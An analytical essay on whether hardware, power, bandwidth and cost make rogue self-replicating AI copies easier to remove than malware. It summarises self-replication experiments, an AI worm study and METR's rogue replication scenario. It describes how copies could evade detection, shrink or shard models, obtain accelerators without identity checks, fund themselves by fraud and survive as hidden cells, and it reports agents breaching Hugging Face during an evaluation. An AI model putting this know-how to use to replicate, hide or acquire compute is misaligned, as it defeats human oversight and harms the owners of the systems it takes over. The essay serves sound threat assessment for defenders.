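# Whether compute and hardware requirements make rogue AI copies easier to remove than malware

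## The argument and the terms it uses

A rogue AI copy is a running instance of an AI model that no responsible person or organisation controls. A criminal group or a government could build and release an AI agent that spreads from machine to machine, or an agent working for a legitimate owner could copy itself elsewhere without permission. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate threats, because an agent acting on its own initiative would first have to get hold of its own model file. Some security specialists expect rogue copies of either kind to be easier to remove than ordinary malware, because an AI model needs hardware that malware doesn't.

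Rogue AI copies are usually compared to computer worms, small programs that spread across a network by copying themselves from one machine to the next. *AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024) says that the worms of the early internet could reach a double-digit percentage of all connected machines within hours, and that only their hosts' bandwidth, processing power, storage and memory limited them. Worms could infect almost any computer with the right flaw. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes how WannaCry, a 2017 worm, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service.

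A capable AI model is a very large file and needs suitable hardware to run at a useful speed. The largest model that Air and colleagues had copy itself takes up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two data-centre chips. Most machines that a worm can infect could not load it. The consultant Jeff Watkins told Live Science, for its article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that "replicating a full LLM is not like copying a small worm across a network" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots).

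### Basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from AI engineering, and the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress, covers nearly all of it. A model's *weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Engineers store them in a file, which must be present wherever the model runs. *Inference* is running a trained model to produce output. Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words averaging roughly three quarters of an English word, so engineers measure a model's speed in tokens per second. An *accelerator* is a chip built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once.

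Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer's website or an API, which lets one program send requests to another.

A language model on its own only produces text. The *harness* is the software that runs the commands the model writes, operates tools and feeds the results back to the model. For Air and colleagues, a complete copy consists of the weights, the harness and the prompt, which is the written instruction that gives the model its task. The weights make up nearly all of the copy's size.

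Making a copy also takes several steps. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built to measure how well models can copy themselves, covers four: obtaining resources, stealing the model's weights, running the model on new hardware, and persisting there for a long time. A thief can steal the weights without an accelerator, but the other steps all depend on having somewhere to run the model.

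### The premises and the objections to them

Set out in order, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A dangerous copy needs scarce hardware, electrical power and money. *Objection:* capable models keep shrinking, and a copy can steal what it cannot buy.
2. Scarce hardware is visible to its owners and suppliers. *Objection:* a rogue copy at work looks much like the legitimate AI work that goes on around it.
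3. A copy denied its hardware stops. *Objection:* the other copies carry on, and the stored weights survive.
4. So rogue copies are more removable than malware. *Objection:* malware has weaknesses of its own that an AI copy need not share.

Rohlf explains the basis for the first premise. To keep running, an AI agent would need computing power, storage, memory and the money to pay for them, and it could work out exactly when they would run out. But he also points out that an agent able to break into the many underused machines on the internet could use them without paying. Guan and colleagues built a worm that did this inside a sealed test network. It ran its model on the GPUs of machines it had taken over, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing. The need for money is therefore the weakest part of the premise, at least for a copy that can hack.

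Hardware is a more serious obstacle. Air and colleagues concede that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, and they think that finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable would be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Their results also show why this might not last. A newer model with less than a quarter as many parameters as their largest one copied itself more often, and it needed one accelerator instead of two. The argument also depends on what counts as a "dangerous" model. Tiny models already run on almost anything, but a model too weak to break into a machine or set up a copy of itself is not much of a threat, however many machines can run it. The premise holds only if the smallest model that can do harm is too large for ordinary hardware to run.

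Experts who spoke to Live Science expected that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would generate a lot of suspicious traffic. Air and colleagues list unusual GPU use, new inference software starting up, and network scanning as further signs, but give two reasons to doubt that defenders would act on them. Their agents transferred files by several methods and configured each copy differently, which leaves no fixed pattern to search for, and companies that work with AI move large models and start inference servers every day. How conspicuous a copy is will therefore depend on where it runs. A 119-gigabyte transfer followed by a GPU running at full load would be very odd in an accountant's office but normal in an AI company.

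A model stops when its machine loses power. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, extends this point to AI systems as a whole, which need people to run the electric grid and to make and replace parts. This dependence is of limited practical use because everyone else relies on the same grid, so defenders would have to identify particular machines and cut those off. Guan and colleagues designed their worm so that each captured GPU machine could do its own reasoning and removing any one machine would not stop the spread.

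The conclusion compares AI copies with malware, so it also depends on how easy malware is to remove. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks that its author chose in advance, and Guan and colleagues note that patching those flaws has so far been enough to interrupt the spread. Rohlf credits the decline of internet-wide worms partly to faster patching, and also to better detection, organised efforts to neutralise outbreaks and a less uniform internet. An AI copy could respond to a patch by looking for another way in. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* says that Anthropic, the AI company, made a similar point in an October 2026 report, warning that replicating models, unlike other malware, could work out how to deal with unfamiliar devices. The conclusion follows only if an AI copy's hardware needs make it easier to remove by more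 than its adaptability makes it harder, and the premises alone do not establish that.

### What "removable" means

Removing a population of rogue copies means finding them, stopping them and keeping them from coming back. Defenders could manage one of these and fail at another, so it helps to assess each one separately.

**Can the copies be found?** Defenders have to find every running copy, or enough of them that the rest cannot rebuild the population. Hardware requirements should help most here, because they narrow the search to machines that can run the model. Laboratory work so far gives little evidence either way, because the targets that Air and colleagues attacked had no intrusion detection, and Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no way to cover its tracks.

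Finding rogue AI copies achieves little if new ones appear faster than defenders can shut down the old ones. In experiments by Air and colleagues, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, which they compared with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. The comparison is somewhat unfair to defenders because the experiments used prepared targets with GPUs already installed, whereas a copy at large would have to search for its next host. The ten-day figure also covers intrusions in general, most of which do not involve running a large model. Conventional worms can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, so on speed of spread alone, an AI copy would leave defenders more time. However, RAND's *Strengthening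 Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

**Can they be kept from returning from a stored file?** Hardware bears less directly on this test than on the other two. Weights stored on a disk aren't running, so they use no accelerator and draw no more power than any other file of their size. A 119-gigabyte file fits on an ordinary portable drive. Chip inventories, power bills and GPU monitoring can reveal a running copy, but not a stored one.

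Tracking down stored copies of an open-weight model would be pointless, since the weights are on public websites. Without being told to, the agent in some of the runs by Air and colleagues downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, instead of copying them from the machine it was on. The International AI Safety Report 2026 states that developers cannot recall open-weight models after release, according to a summary in Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026). A closed model's stolen weights would exist in fewer places at first, and defenders might conceivably delete every copy, but they could never be sure they had.

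Dormant weights are less of a threat than a dormant worm. A worm can usually run on the machine where it is stored, but a large model needs an accelerator, and a person or a small conventional program left behind for the purpose has to start it. Once the model is running, it can be detected again. Hardware limits therefore cannot prevent a model from returning, but they may give defenders another chance to remove it each time it does. The value of that chance depends on whether anyone is still monitoring the hardware months after the first outbreak.

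### Three kinds of rogue copy

The argument changes a good deal with the place where the model does its computing.

The argument best fits *a copy on data-centre accelerators*, which runs a large model at full speed on hijacked or rented chips. Every one of those chips has an owner who pays for its power and can switch it off. In their most realistic trial, Air and colleagues used machines of this sort, rented from commercial cloud providers on three continents. The dispute about these copies is mostly over how easily they could be detected, because data centres also have the most legitimate AI work for a rogue copy to hide among.

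*A copy on cheap, scattered devices* doesn't need scarce hardware, but it runs slowly. Sharding, which means splitting one model across several machines, lets small devices together run a model that none of them could hold alone. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's researchers tried this with 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each, which together produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 18 words a minute. No cloud provider oversees such devices, and few people check their television boxes for intruders. But the machines have to exchange data constantly to run a sharded model, and that traffic could expose them. It is also unclear whether a model that fits on such hardware can copy itself, since in Anthropic's tests the small models could not complete the copying sequence without help from a far larger one.

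Both kinds of copy are *weight-based replicators* if they spread like computer worms, carrying or downloading their own weights and running them on the machines they take over.

*A copy that calls a hosted model*, or *hosted-model replicator*, copies only its prompt, stored memory and harness, not the model's weights. It sends its requests over the internet to a model that someone else runs. It is therefore about as small as a conventional worm, and the first premise hardly applies to the infected machine, which needs no accelerator. The scarce hardware is in the provider's data centre, and the provider can refuse further requests. This gives defenders something close to an off switch, provided that the provider notices the misuse and the copies cannot simply move to another account or company. Guan and colleagues chose a locally run model for their worm because a commercial provider could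 have monitored or revoked its access.

One program can combine these arrangements. In the worm that Guan and colleagues built, captured machines with a GPU ran the model, and weaker devices that could not run it sent queries to those machines. The weaker devices thus behaved like hosted-model copies, with another infected machine as the host. If defenders cleared every GPU machine, the rest of the network would stay infected but have no model to use until the worm captured another GPU.

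## Calculation: what one copy needs in memory, power, bandwidth and money

Simple arithmetic can largely test the argument's first premise, that a dangerous copy needs scarce hardware. Most of the arithmetic concerns memory, because a machine that cannot hold a model's weights in memory runs it extremely slowly or not at all.

### Memory

The memory that a running model needs is

**memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory**

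Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights. Developers commonly store each one in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes.

*Quantisation* means storing the weights with fewer bits each. Four bits can represent only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for sixteen bits, so engineers round each weight to the nearest available value. To limit the error, they divide the weights into small groups and store a separate scale for each group, which typically makes the file about a tenth larger than the formula predicts. At 4 bits, the 27-billion-parameter model shrinks to about 13.5 gigabytes. The loss in quality is usually slight at 8 bits and easier to notice at 4, though it varies with the model and the task. Rohlf points out that an agent short of resources could quantise its own weights, accepting lower accuracy to keep running. The 119-gigabyte file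 that Air and colleagues had their agents copy contained a 122-billion-parameter model, so each weight took about 8 bits, half the usual 16.

Working memory holds the model's intermediate results for the text it is handling. For every token, each layer keeps two lists of numbers so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again before writing the next word. In a model with 64 layers and lists of 1,024 numbers at 2 bytes each, this comes to about 262 kilobytes per token, or 26 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. Many newer designs need much less, but an agent breaking into a server builds up a long text because it has to keep track of its commands and their output. Air and colleagues split the job between two agents so that neither would run out of room, but overflow was still one of the usual causes of failure once the second agent had started. The problem would be worse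 on a machine that can only just hold the weights.

Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*. Their weights are divided into many blocks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. The 122-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, is one of these, and the "A10B" in its name means that about 10 billion parameters are active at a time. It needs roughly as much calculation per token as an ordinary 10-billion-parameter model, but the machine has to store all 122 billion parameters because the next token may require different experts.

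The table below applies the formula to four model sizes. Nine billion parameters is typical of models that people run on laptops. Air and colleagues got models with 27 billion and 122 billion parameters to copy themselves, and 744 billion is in the range of large open-weight models. The hardware in each row leaves some room for working memory. Power is the manufacturer's maximum rating for the chips alone, and rent is for a month of 730 hours.

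| Parameters and precision | Weights | Hardware that holds them | Chip power | Monthly rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion, 4-bit | 4.5 GB | One 8 GB gaming card | about 0.1 kW | under $124 |
| 9 billion, 16-bit | 18 GB | One RTX 3090 gaming card (24 GB) | 0.35 kW | $124 |
| 27 billion, 4-bit | 13.5 GB | One RTX 3090 (24 GB) | 0.35 kW | $124 |
| 27 billion, 16-bit | 54 GB | One RTX PRO 6000 workstation card (96 GB) | 0.3 kW | $365 |
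| 122 billion, 4-bit | 61 GB | One RTX PRO 6000 (96 GB) | 0.3 kW | $365 |
| 122 billion, 16-bit | 244 GB | Four H100 accelerators (320 GB) | 2.8 kW | $8,600 |
| 744 billion, 4-bit | 372 GB | Eight H100s (640 GB) | 5.6 kW | $17,200 |
| 744 billion, 16-bit | 1,488 GB | Twenty-four H100s (1,920 GB) | 16.8 kW | $51,700 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose how many parameters their leading closed models have, so nobody outside those companies can add a row for them. Watkins told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present because it needs too many resources. He may well be right, but he gave no figure, and there is no public one to check his claim against. Air and colleagues also expect that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure. They add that a rogue model could avoid this by installing a smaller model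 in its place, in which case the smaller model's requirements would apply.

### Rent and power

The H100 rents in the table use a price of $2.95 per chip per hour on 28 November, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The rents for the smaller cards use prices listed on 3 December by a price tracker, *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index*: $0.17 an hour for an RTX 3090 and $0.50 for an RTX PRO 6000. The tracker shows individual offers, many from small hosts, and earns commission on rentals. Its prices are best read as the low end of the market.

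H100 rental prices depend on how they are measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Chinese prices can be lower. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* describes an offer of 14.58 yuan (about $2) per chip per hour, but only to a customer leasing 128 servers for five years, which a rogue copy is unlikely to be able to do. Buying makes even less sense for anyone who expects to move soon, because a complete H100 server costs 3.4 million yuan, or forty months' rent, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*.

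Running the 122-billion-parameter model in the form that Air and colleagues used, on two H100s, would cost about $4,300 a month at the November price. The tracker also had a much cheaper offer of AMD's MI300X accelerator, which has 192 gigabytes of memory, at $0.50 an hour. One of those would hold the same file for $365 a month, but the price was 79 per cent below the tracker's 90-day median, so many such chips may not have been available. An offer of eight modified gaming cards with 384 gigabytes between them, at $3.74 an hour, could just hold the 744-billion-parameter model at 4 bits for about $2,700 a month, leaving 12 gigabytes for working memory. H100s are expensive largely because they are fast, so a copy that can run slowly could use cheaper hardware.

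GPU rents have risen since January by 160 per cent for the H200, 65 per cent for the RTX PRO 6000 and 35 per cent for the H100, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* (2026). Even the six-year-old A100 has become more expensive to rent. Capable models are also getting smaller, so the cost of running a model of a given ability won't necessarily rise with GPU rents.

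A criminal group could afford to run one copy at any of these costs, and so could a copy with an income. Rohlf puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, which would pay for a copy on two H100s for almost a century. Cost is a bigger obstacle for a large population. Ten thousand such copies would cost about $43 million a month at the November price, unless they stole their computing power.

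Electricity use gives defenders little help in finding a copy either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks the AI industry, notes that a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, cooling and other overheads also use power. A copy on two H100s would therefore use about 2.8 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric kettle. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 amounted to about 1.7 million *H100-equivalents*, a measure of computing power expressed as a number of H100s. Two H100s would be about a millionth of that. The owner of a small office might notice a machine drawing kilowatts all night, but nobody will find a single copy in a large data centre from the power bill. The largest model in the table, at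 16 bits, would need about 34 kilowatts with overheads, and few buildings other than data centres could supply that much power to one room and keep it cool.

### Bandwidth

Transfer time is the file's size in bits divided by the connection's speed. A hundred gigabytes is 800 gigabits, which takes about 13 minutes to transfer at 1 gigabit per second, a modest speed for a data centre, and about 11 hours at 20 megabits per second, a common upload speed for a home connection. The next table compares models with three well-known pieces of malware: Slammer, a worm that spread between database servers in 2003; Mirai, which hijacked cameras and home routers in 2016 to form a *botnet*, a network of machines under common control; and WannaCry.

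| File | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 20 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 376 bytes | 3 microseconds | 0.15 milliseconds |
| Mirai | roughly 100 KB, depending on the device | under a millisecond | 0.04 seconds |
| WannaCry | about 3.7 MB | 0.03 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 9 billion parameters, 4-bit | 4.5 GB | 36 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 27 billion, 4-bit | 13.5 GB | 1.8 minutes | 1.5 hours |
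| 122 billion, as Air and colleagues copied it | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 13 hours |
| 744 billion, 4-bit | 372 GB | 50 minutes | 41 hours |
| 744 billion, 16-bit | 1,488 GB | 3.3 hours | 7 days |

These are minimum times for an uninterrupted transfer at full speed. The 119-gigabyte file is about 32,000 times the size of WannaCry and more than 300 million times the size of Slammer, which fit in a single network packet. Even the smallest model in the table is more than a thousand times the size of WannaCry.

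Slammer could send itself to one address after another without waiting for a reply, whereas a copy sending 119 gigabytes over a home connection would complete fewer than two transfers a day, and each would fail if either machine went offline for long. Transfers caused problems even in the laboratory, where Air and colleagues list timeouts among the typical causes of failure. On a data-centre connection, though, the delay is small, and finding another machine to break into would probably take longer than sending the files to it.

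### Would anyone notice 100 gigabytes?

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, thinks file size would expose a rogue copy. He told The Guardian, in remarks that Futurism reports, that a skilled intruder tries to be quiet, and that sending 100 gigabytes across a company network after every break-in would be like "walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". He expected the results of Air and colleagues to look much less frightening in a business with even a medium level of monitoring.

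A copy of an open-weight model can send only its harness and prompt to the next victim and have that machine download the weights from a public repository. This happened in some of the runs by Air and colleagues, though the agent in those runs was most often Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that was installing the open-weight model rather than itself. Downloading the weights this way avoids a slow upload from a home connection and leaves no large transfer between the two infected machines for an investigator to trace. The download also comes from a reputable site that AI engineers use all the time.

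But the new host still has to receive the whole file. A company that measures how much data each of its machines receives would see the same 119 gigabytes arrive from a different address. Downloading also makes the copy depend on a site that the company can block, and whose operator may keep records of who downloaded what. The reply doesn't apply to a stolen closed model unless somebody has already published its weights. In most of the successful runs, the agents copied the file directly, as O'Reilly assumed they would.

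O'Reilly's objection is weaker still when the model is small. The 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits is about 13.5 gigabytes, smaller than many video games, and few administrators would investigate a download of that size. The objection also assumes a monitored company network, but nobody watches the traffic of home computers and many rented servers. Even on a monitored network, a 119-gigabyte transfer takes only 16 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, so a person responding to an alarm would rarely be in time to stop it. Defenders would still learn from the alarm which machine to clean, which is almost as useful for removal. O'Reilly is therefore right about models of 100 gigabytes or more spreading through an ordinary, well-run office, though such offices are also the places least likely to have the accelerators those models need.

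### How many machines could host a copy

The best count covers data-centre accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably in operation, since new chips take months to install. Jason Li, in the Epoch AI analysis *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's other figures imply that about 12 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the start of that period, which would make about 31 million by mid-2026.

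The capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by 4.6 times, because the newest chips have more and faster memory as well as more computing power. That figure is theoretical, and one of the newest systems delivered only about half the predicted throughput when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter is growing by about 2.5 times a year. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world is on course for about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028.

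If every H100-equivalent were an actual H100, the mid-2026 stock could hold about 15 million copies of the 122-billion-parameter model on two chips each, or nearly 4 million copies of the 744-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on eight chips each. These are rough upper limits, because an H100-equivalent measures calculations per second, not memory, and most of the chips are busy and protected by some kind of security. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These five companies could in principle inspect most of the stock, which is a much better position than defenders have against an ordinary worm. But they rent many of those chips to customers, and a thief who takes over a customer's account can use the chips without breaking into the cloud company. The other 29 per cent, about 9 million H100-equivalents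 if the share has not changed, belongs to owners ranging from smaller cloud companies to universities.

Consumer graphics cards are harder to count, because Epoch AI's database covers only dedicated AI accelerators and card makers do not publish sales by memory size. Valve reported that its online game shop, Steam, had 132 million monthly players in 2021. Cards with 8 gigabytes of memory are now ordinary in gaming computers, while those with 24 gigabytes or more probably make up a few in every hundred. These figures suggest that roughly a hundred million gaming computers could hold the 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, and that several million could comfortably hold the 27-billion-parameter one. Both numbers are guesses to the nearest power of ten. Cards with 16 gigabytes could also fit the 27-billion-parameter model, but with little working memory.

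Some computers share one large pool of memory between the main processor and the graphics processor, so a model can use nearly all of it. Apple's recent computers work this way, and so does Nvidia's GB10, a desktop system with 119 usable gigabytes that the price tracker lists at $0.32 an hour. A GB10 holds the 122-billion-parameter model at 4 bits with 58 gigabytes left over. Apple has sold a desktop with 512 gigabytes, enough for the 744-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. These machines have plenty of memory, but it is slower than an accelerator's. They suit mixture-of-experts models because the processor reads only the active experts for each token. Nobody publishes a count of these machines by memory size, but those with 64 gigabytes or more are expensive and most buyers choose far less, so the total with that much memory is unlikely to exceed a few million. An ordinary server can also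 run a model from its main memory without a graphics processor, though slowly, and many servers have hundreds of gigabytes of main memory.

The 9-billion-parameter model fits on a large share of the world's personal computers, so the hardware it needs is not scarce. Most computers cannot hold the 122-billion-parameter model, but millions of accelerators and many expensive desktops can, so its hardware is scarce only compared with the computers a worm can use. Hardware for the 744-billion-parameter model is scarce, since only a small number of unusual machines outside data centres could hold it. The same is probably true of closed frontier models, though this is an inference from how their developers run them, not from published sizes.

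The 27-billion-parameter model matters most because Air and colleagues have shown that it can copy itself, but it is also the hardest to classify as needing scarce or common hardware. At 16 bits it needs more memory than any single gaming card has, while at 4 bits it fits on millions of them. Air and colleagues therefore describe it as within reach of consumer hardware, but they ran it on an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory and never tested it on a gaming card. Whether the hardware for a self-copying model is still scarce depends partly on whether this one can still copy itself after quantisation, with much less working memory.

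## Scenario analysis: whether rogue copies could obtain enough computing power

Millions of machines could hold a model that can copy itself, but rogue copies would have to gain and keep access to those machines. Nobody has reported a self-sustaining population of rogue copies, so the debate relies on scenarios, in which an author lists the steps such a population would have to take and judges how hard each would be.

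In November 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, published a detailed scenario, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes. It starts with a capable model whose weights have been released by the developer or stolen. Some copies then run with nobody in charge. They earn money, spend it on accelerators, run more copies and hide from the authorities. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes saw no decisive barrier to the copies growing into a population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. People had already debated many of the same steps on the forum LessWrong, in comments on a post by Segerie (2024), *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*.

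Anyone can already download the weights of the models that copied themselves in the experiments by Air and colleagues. A leading closed model would still have to get its weights out or recreate them, and it would then be very hard to account for every copy. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) points out that the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte. A government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model might still be unable to prove this to other governments.

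### Income

METR's main example of illicit income is business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a supplier or senior manager and persuades a company to pay money into the wrong account. METR estimates that rogue copies with 5 per cent of this market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Victims reported losses of about $2.9 billion to the FBI in 2023, and 5 per cent of that is $145 million, so METR's figure presumably includes fraud not reported to the FBI. The 5 per cent share is an assumption. No data show how much of the market AI agents could take from human fraudsters, who can use the same models.

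Rohlf's October 2024 essay is otherwise sceptical, but he thinks a capable agent could support itself even without crime. He lists freelance writing, software development and bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws. One bounty can be worth tens of thousands of dollars, and an agent working around the clock could get by on jobs that pay too little to support a person. On crime, he cites estimates that North Korea stole between $600 million and $1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022.

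The table converts these sums into the number of H100s the copies could rent if they spent everything they earned. At the price of $2.95 an hour used earlier, renting one H100 costs about $25,800 a year. Each copy of the 122-billion-parameter model is assumed to occupy two chips. The last column compares the number of chips rented with the roughly 31 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026.

| Yearly income | H100s it would rent | Copies | Share of world stock |
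|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million (one average ransomware payment) | 190 | 95 | 0.0006% |
| $145 million (5% of the fraud reported to the FBI) | 5,600 | 2,800 | 0.02% |
| $258 million | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.03% |
| $1 billion (upper estimate for North Korea's thefts) | 38,700 | 19,300 | 0.12% |
| $40 billion | 1.55 million | 775,000 | 5% |

METR's researchers disagreed about whether a rogue population would reach 10,000 H100-equivalents. At these prices, that much computing power would cost about $258 million a year. This is within METR's range for income from fraud, so a modest change in the assumed market share could determine whether the population reaches that size. The number of copies understates the work they could do, because one running model can handle many tasks at once.

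Rogue copies might earn less from lawful work than Rohlf expects. A commenter under Segerie's post argued that companies running similar agents lawfully would push the price of AI services down to roughly the cost of the computing. Rogue copies also have to pay for concealment, so they would lose money on every job. This is a good reason to doubt that a population of rogue copies could support itself through lawful work, but it doesn't apply to copies that commit fraud or steal computing power. The table is also irrelevant to copies that steal computing power, because they are limited by the number of machines they can break into and keep control of.

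### Hardware without a legal identity

Rogue copies could not sign a contract in their own name, but METR thinks they could obtain accelerators without any legal standing. Wijk, who works on threat modelling and risk assessment at METR, made the same argument in a LessWrong comment on Segerie's post (*All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*). He named three obstacles for copies that already have money: getting the chips, installing and maintaining any that they don't rent, and evading the police. He thought getting the chips was a minor obstacle because nobody tracks the great majority of gaming cards or many data-centre chips, some sellers and cloud companies barely check who their customers are, and a copy could hire people or set up companies to buy for it.

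One person in the thread reported renting three servers with eight H100s each during the previous week without any identity check. Those 24 accelerators are enough to run the 744-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. This is only an anecdote, but it is more direct than most of the evidence in this debate. The smuggling of AI chips also suggests that rogue copies could obtain computing power. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may be missing from the financial and supply-chain records that investigators would normally use to trace them. However, smugglers sell to organisations with staff, premises and bank accounts. The trade shows that accelerators can reach a prohibited buyer, but not that a buyer with no human members could install them and keep them working.

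The need for human help is a weakness in this part of the scenario. The threat of arrest could deter the people who take delivery of the chips, connect them and replace a failed power supply, though Rohlf thinks it would do little to deter an AI agent: "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." Any of these people could also talk to the police or switch the machines off. A copy that rents its chips avoids most of the hardware work, but the cloud company controls the machine.

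Wijk suggested that copies could put their own small data centres in ordinary offices, since each would need little power. This is plausible for a model on two H100s, which draws about 2.8 kilowatts with overheads. A frontier model might need far more, and he estimated whether it could run on servers in different places, linked by a connection of 1 gigabyte per second. Nobody tested the result, but the arithmetic is easy to follow:

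1. Suppose the model has 10 trillion parameters at one byte each, or 10 terabytes. Twenty servers with eight H100s each have 12.8 terabytes of memory between them, which leaves some room for working memory.
2. Each server holds some of the model's layers and passes its result to the next. For each token, the result is a list of 32,768 numbers, or about 32 kilobytes.
3. The connection could therefore carry about 30,000 tokens per second. Wijk halved this to 15,000 to be realistic.
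4. If the model uses a quarter of its parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, each server performs about 250 billion operations per token.
5. At 15,000 tokens per second, that keeps each server's chips about 20 to 25 per cent busy.

Wijk called the connection speed borderline but probably good enough. He also warned that the results would be worse for a model that uses a smaller share of its parameters, as newer models do. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model uses about a twelfth. At that ratio, the chips in his example would be only about 8 per cent busy, although the copies would still get their 15,000 tokens per second. Renting the 160 H100s would cost about $345,000 a month. If the copies owned the servers instead, they would need twenty sites, each with about 11 kilowatts of power and a connection 400 times as fast as the home upload speed used earlier. A criminal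 organisation could arrange that, but it would take much more work than hiding a computer in an office cupboard.

### Could the authorities shut them down?

METR judged that shutting down a rogue population running on hidden clusters of accelerators would be impractical. In a comment, Wijk suggested that such a population might survive as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each able to work out its own security, so that the methods used to find one would not expose the rest. His evidence was that insurgent groups and hacker networks have been very hard to eliminate completely, even when governments spend heavily on it.

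This is an argument by analogy, though the history of cybercrime gives it some support. Europol announced in January 2021 that an international police operation had taken control of the servers behind Emotet, a large botnet, and criminals had rebuilt it by November. But Emotet's operators could start again with ordinary computers, while each AI cell would need to replace its accelerators. Cells running the same model might also make the same mistakes, so catching one could help investigators catch others. Wijk assumes that each cell would have enough skilled labour to avoid this, but no experiment has tested whether copies of one model develop independent precautions.

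Segerie went further and called a fully adaptable rogue agent "unkillable", basing this on stored weights rather than hidden clusters. He argued that the original weights file would already be on file-sharing networks, so even restarting every machine at the big cloud companies would not be enough, and one survivor could start a new population. He allowed that early versions would probably be "very dumb" and that people could stop them if the agents caused enough disruption. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, cites his post but drops much of this caution. It states that once an AI system can replicate reliably, measures such as shutting down servers become ineffective.

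That is too strong, since stored weights still need a suitable machine before they can run again. Segerie's argument shows that defenders could not expect to remove every copy, but they might still keep the number of running copies low. Barnett rates the release of autonomous AI models as almost impossible to reverse, but this too is a judgement about permanent removal, and is weak evidence of how many copies would be running at any time.

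### Rohlf's doubts, two years on

Rohlf concluded in October 2024 that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. He argued that large models need particular GPUs, and that an agent attacking a remote system usually can't study it closely enough to find new flaws. He added that companies already know how to confine agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. His main reason was that no existing model could exploit live systems in the way replication requires or plan its own sources of income.

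Later events have undermined the claim about hacking. In laboratory tests, agents have broken into prepared machines and copied models onto them, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, as OpenAI later reported. The incident also casts doubt on his view that confining agents is fairly straightforward, at least as companies actually do it. He also expected defenders to use the same capabilities to find and fix flaws, and would probably say that this will restore the balance between attackers and defenders. It may do so, but only on machines whose owners install the fixes.

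His point about GPUs has held up better, although smaller models have weakened it. He says little in his essay about operational fragility, the tendency of a long-running system to break down without people to maintain it. He mentions hardware and software failures mainly as a reason an agent might want to replicate, since spare copies would protect it. A stronger sceptical argument would estimate how often an unattended copy fails and how often it repairs itself, but he gives no figures for either.

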